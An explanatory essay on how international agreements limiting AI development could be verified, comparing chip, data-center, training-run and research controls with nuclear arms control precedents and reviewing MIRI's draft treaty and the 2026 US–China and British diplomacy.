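Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on certain AI research but leaves open what the ban should cover. Twelve of them apply to declared organizations such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. An AI system could review all their code and report only whether it found a violation, which would protect trade secrets. Full-time auditors could work on site, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could also register their plans in advance, mainly to prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse.

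If an agreement also restricted research into better AI chips, verifiers could work with the few companies that sell chip design software. They could also take new chips apart to see whether performance had improved.

Five mechanisms depend on monitored chips. The most useful may be reviewing the code of every large training run for methods that nobody has published or declared. A secret team could invent a better method on a small cluster, but would be tempted to use it on a large, declared one, where inspectors might recognize it. Code review wouldn't work if the team also had a large secret data center.

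Eight more methods target secret projects, and most of these rely on people. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission offers them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who was willing to join. International inspectors could search premises at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand such inspections, but none has ever done so.

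The remaining three would keep algorithms, data and AI systems capable of doing research from spreading. They would prevent violations more than detect them.

The strongest argument that human sources could work is that few people can advance the most capable models. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, so others might notice if a government recruited many. Scher also guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on this research to 1% to 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. A state running its own secret program would be the least affected, since its researchers would have legal protection at home.

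AI systems are also taking over more of the research. Once they can do all of it, a secret project will need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any researchers, so human sources will become much less useful. Scher is unsure how easy a ban would be to verify. The proposals for declared organizations look workable, mostly because companies and regulators already do similar things, but detecting a secret state project would depend largely on luck.

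### How efficiency moves the boundary

Better methods steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability. If the amount falls by a factor of *r* each year and the training time stays the same, then:

chips needed after *t* years = chips needed now ÷ *r*ᵗ

If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, a task that takes 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years and 10,000 shortly afterward. But *r* is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement each year. A more recent best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by finding the model that reached each level of capability with the least computing and measuring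 how fast that amount fell.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Time from 100,000 chips to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.3 years to 15 months |
| Threefold example | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, 80% interval | 2- to 50-fold | 3.3 years to 7 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60-fold | Under 7 months |

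New chips shorten these times further because they do more computing per watt. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this improves 1.6-fold each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in methods, that would cut the power needed for the same result 4.8-fold a year. In roughly 20 months, a task that needs a 130 to 150 MW site today would fit within 10 MW, about the smallest site that satellites can reliably recognize. With Epoch's tenfold yearly gain in methods, it would take about 11 months.

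A state that can't get new chips still benefits from better AI methods. Suppose it hides 10,000 H100s when an agreement starts, and half fail within three years. If methods improve threefold each year, the remaining 5,000 can then do work that would have taken 135,000 at the start. Verifiers therefore can't just wait for old, unmonitored chips to wear out.

These calculations assume that the state can use every improvement, which may be too pessimistic about verification. According to Epoch AI, transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If much of the measured progress comes from methods that help more at larger scales, small clusters gain efficiency more slowly than the average rate. The evidence is thin, though, because the underlying study extrapolates from small experiments to training runs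 at least 100,000 times larger.

Epoch also thinks that most of the improvement may come from better training data, including answers written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of training on a larger model's outputs, kept 97% of that model's capabilities with about 3% of the computing. A state with a stolen copy of a leading model, or paid access to one, could use the same technique to catch up with relatively little computing, though it would help much less in overtaking everyone else.

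Without an agreement, a hidden cluster would also fall further behind the leaders, whose training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. An agreement that froze those runs would give a cheat with a modest secret cluster a better chance of catching up.

A limit on what models can do would not loosen this way as methods improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. But Kaplan notes that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Verifiers would also need access to a model to measure its loss, so they couldn't check a model they didn't know existed.

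## What the gaps mean for international agreements

Arms control negotiators have faced similar gaps before, and they often limited agreements to what each side could observe. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never settled this and other differences, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

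The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Launch silos are large and fixed, so analysts could count them in satellite images. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. The agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count, and both sides went on to fit several warheads to a single missile. A cap on data centers' power would have a similar weakness, because operators could upgrade their chips.

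The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, and checking compliance required much closer access. The banned Soviet SS-20 had the same first stage as the legal SS-25, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. American inspectors therefore lived beside the Votkinsk factory that assembled SS-25s, and they checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years.

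AI chips are harder to control than missiles. START I, a 1991 treaty, allowed each side 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, while the world has tens of millions of H100-equivalents. A missile has one purpose, but the same chips can switch from serving a search engine to serving an intelligence agency within a day. Chips are also easy to move. A day of Huawei's estimated output would fit in a delivery van, so inspectors at a factory gate would have to check small vehicles as well as large ones.

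Verifiers can count data centers whatever their purpose. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, therefore goes too far when it argues that treating AI as a weapon to count and cap is a category error because AI is a general-purpose capability. But dual use does make limits more disruptive, since they also restrict ordinary business.

Baker (2023) is more optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluding that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. That preparation, most of which is still to be done, includes secure ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an incomplete first system whose gaps states could close quickly once they had the political will.

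### Five kinds of agreement

How much the gaps matter depends on what an agreement is supposed to limit:

| Agreement | Stages it relies on | Visible without consent | Access it needs | Violation likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on chip production | Fabrication, packaging and memory | Fabs, and the makers of individual chips | Permanent inspectors in fabs and packaging plants | AI dies made between batches of phone processors |
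| Declaration of large data centers | Construction, power draw | Most sites above 10 MW, if nobody hides them | Occasional visits | A small, disguised or underground site |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Power draw, training runs | Sites large enough for such a run | Usage records from every large site | A run logged as other work or split among sites |
| Cap on training compute | Sale, construction, power draw, training runs | A rough upper limit on each known site's computing | Continuous monitoring of chips, and a search for hidden ones | A run at a secret site |
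| Restrictions on research | Research, training runs | Published papers, researchers changing jobs | Interviews, audits and code review | A small team working in secret |

A limit on chip production has the advantage that only a few companies would have to admit inspectors. The most important one, TSMC, is in Taiwan, whose diplomatic status complicates any treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

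To enforce a production limit, inspectors would have to count new chips accurately. If Huawei makes the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects for 2026, a 5% undercount would miss 44,000 of them. At the utilization DeepSeek reported for V3, the missed chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 11 weeks. A production limit also would not cover existing chips, so it would slow the growth of computing power without restricting how anyone uses that power.

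**Declared data centers.** Declaring large data centers is the easiest of the five commitments to check. Under START I, the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms and diagrams of the sites. A data center of 100 MW or more is at least as conspicuous as a missile silo. A state that left one off its list would risk exposure for little benefit, since its rival would probably already have pictures of the site. The declaration would give inspectors a list of sites to visit under a stricter agreement, though it wouldn't limit anything by itself.

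Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size before it began. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if it found discrepancies.

A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow to announce launches of long-range missiles at least 24 hours ahead is a precedent for declaring AI training runs in advance. Early-warning satellites could detect an unannounced launch within minutes, but they can't detect a training run. If verifiers discovered an undeclared run only after it had finished, an agreement on training runs would have given no warning.

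States would have less reason to cheat on an agreement to announce large training runs than on a cap, because they could legally carry out a large run by announcing it. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side is sure that a temporary lead would last. A state that expected its lead to become decisive would have little reason to give its rival notice.

Verifying a cap on training compute means measuring something that nobody can see from outside. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, had a milder version of this problem. It entered into force only in 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on ways to measure explosions at the test site. Even without access to the site, foreign seismometers could give a rough estimate of an explosion's size, whereas training runs produce no comparable signal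 abroad.

A cap on computing would become looser each year unless states also restricted research into better methods. That restriction is the hardest of the five commitments to verify. MIRI, which wrote the draft treaty, worries about sudden jumps as well as gradual progress. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computing needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would at least have warning that gradual progress was making the cap too loose, but they might have none before a jump. States could lower the cap, but a lower cap is harder to verify.

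### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft combines strict limits on training with chip tracking and research restrictions. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all mental tasks, which MIRI believes could cause human extinction.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which includes any further training of existing models. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to let the treaty's technical staff review all the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then both have to approve the run in writing, at the site. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.

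Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site and register the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical staff certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

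The main cap is low by today's standards. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much computing as the cap allows, and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about ten times as much. MIRI chose a low number partly to leave a margin for better training methods. It would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. MIRI also concedes that the agreement would give up America's lead in AI and might expose sensitive information, and that governments are not yet willing to adopt it.

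The draft's limits leave a gap for the smallest clusters. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, which assumes they run roughly three times as fast as DeepSeek's chips did when training V3. At V3's utilization, they would need three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and nearly six years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster this small poses little threat to the main cap. But it could reach the post-training cap in seven months without being large enough to require monitoring.

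### Which thresholds are too low to verify?

Only four of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare give numerical thresholds. One is MIRI's draft. The others are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. Some of the limits are on computing speed, and the table converts these into numbers of H100s. The third column assumes V3's utilization and chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

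| Proposal | Cap on a training run | Site that could reach the cap in 100 days | Cap on a cluster | Licensing or monitoring starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 340 H100-equivalents, 0.3 MW | None given | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,400 H100-equivalents, 3 MW | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 340,000 H100-equivalents, 290 MW | About 10,000 H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 100 H100s |
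| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 340,000 H100-equivalents, 290 MW | About 100,000 H100s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1,000 H100s |

Satellite searches become unreliable below about 10 MW, even when nobody is hiding the site. A 10 MW site with these chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A state could therefore exceed any lower cap, including the caps of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, at a single site that satellites might miss.

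A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is about eight times that amount, so anyone secretly exceeding the cap would need a much larger site, several linked sites, or many years. However, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform slightly more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

The cluster sizes at which licensing or monitoring would start are all too small to identify in satellite images. Such thresholds can still be useful, because they would work for companies that obey the law and for chips that a registry already tracks. But a government can't use them to confirm that another has no secret clusters.

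Raising a cap makes it easier to verify but allows more dangerous training. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 100 times the compute of LongCat-2.0's pretraining, which MIRI would consider far too much. If a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP were cut to a third each year to offset a threefold yearly gain in training methods, within two years it would fall below what one 10 MW site can do in a year.

### Access that reassures one side and exposes the other

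Verifiers can find smaller violations if they get more access, but they also learn more about things the inspected state has good reason to keep secret. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. In simplified form, their argument is that an agreement is possible only if:

access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

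If the condition fails, states may keep arming even though both would prefer a verified limit. CNAS (2022) adds that states find it hardest to trust each other during intense military competition, when they most need arms control.

The conflict is worse for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are easy to recognize from a distance, with biological weapons. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and inspectors who check what it is producing may see a company's trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two, because they are easy to spot but may handle both commercial and military work. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

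Daley argues that AI can make this conflict self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. The other side becomes less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first state more worried about spying. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations in limited data, but it also helps them extract secrets from it. The inspected state has to consider what a rival could learn from stored records using the AI systems available several years from now.

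The usual reply is that inspectors can check compliance without seeing the secrets. They could receive only hashes of network traffic, or only a pass-or-fail result from a jointly verified data center. This would reduce the left side of the inequality, possibly enough to make an agreement acceptable.

Daley supports such methods and wants them to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. But this is still unproven against a hostile government. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, not in a whole monitoring system. A cryptographic protocol can also limit only what its own messages reveal, so a rival could still combine a series of harmless-looking reports with satellite images and hiring data to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments.

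The argument that verification can protect secrets is most convincing for model weights and code, because inspectors can test these without taking copies away. It is much weaker for the number and location of chips, which a registry has to disclose. Military computing is probably the hardest case, since governments would want to exempt it entirely. If an agreement exempted 10,000 H100s for classified work, those chips could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP cap in three and a half days.

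### How much cheating can an agreement tolerate?

Since no agreement can rule out secret violations, governments have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that this is ultimately a political decision. In the debate over a complete nuclear test ban, no seismologist had calculated that three inspections a year were enough, or that seven were. Opponents of the ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but they tended to assume conditions that made it easy. A debate about an AI treaty could go the same way, with opponents citing underwater data centers as proof that verification is hopeless.

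A simple model shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if the other side catches it, and the chance of detection is *p*. Cheating doesn't pay when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If a government would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from being caught, a detection chance above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90%. Verifiers can accept a lower chance of detection when a violation brings little advantage or the penalty is severe. The model assumes that the government knows these numbers and that its rivals would impose the penalty, and both are doubtful.

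How much a state gains from a secret data center depends heavily on the agreement's terms. If states had agreed only to declare their data centers, a state that left out a 10 MW site with chips like Colossus 2's would hide computing capacity equal to about 1% of Colossus 2's. That would hardly change the balance between the United States and China. Similarly, START I allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads, so 60 hidden ones would have added only 1%. But if the agreement capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same data center could reach the cap in three days and perform about 130 times that much computing in a year.

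MIRI's draft leaves almost no room for error because MIRI thinks nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. This is why the draft calls for such intrusive inspections and for limits on research. Governments that see AI mainly as a source of military or economic advantage could accept more undetected cheating, as long as they could catch up after discovering it. Daley's standard is that verifiers should find consequential violations early enough to respond. By that standard, an agreement on data centers looks much more practical than a low cap on training.

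### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Governments have not yet started choosing a threshold. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the United States called the technology "super intelligence". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

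The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

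Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and will pursue this before introducing an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact. Other countries could observe little of what these guardrails or the US–China commitments promise:

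| Commitment | Proposed or agreed by | What other countries could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | United States and China | Whether the meetings take place |
| Channel for AI incidents | United States and China | Whether a government reports incidents that the other side already knows about |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | United States and China, according to Bessent | Nothing, without access to command systems |
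| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Britain | Test results, if developers share them |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Britain | What developers publish, but not what they leave out |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Britain | Whether developers let the experts in |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Britain | Nothing specific |

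The military commitment would be especially hard to verify. A missile strike looks the same from outside whether an officer or a computer chose the target, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still counts as "involved". The British proposal for independent experts is the most promising of the seven, because the experts would know if a developer refused them access. It could also grow into something closer to an inspection system. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

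None of these commitments mentions chips, data centers or the size of training runs, so satellites and chip registries have nothing to check yet. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements also have no oversight. They consider this a fragile political choice because such agreements have no enforcement mechanism to slow their collapse when trust deteriorates.

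States could begin technical work before they agree on any limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles and could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. The US–China dialogue would be a natural place to compare results. The two governments could also exchange lists of their data centers above 100 MW, which would reveal few secrets because each can already photograph most of the other's sites from orbit.
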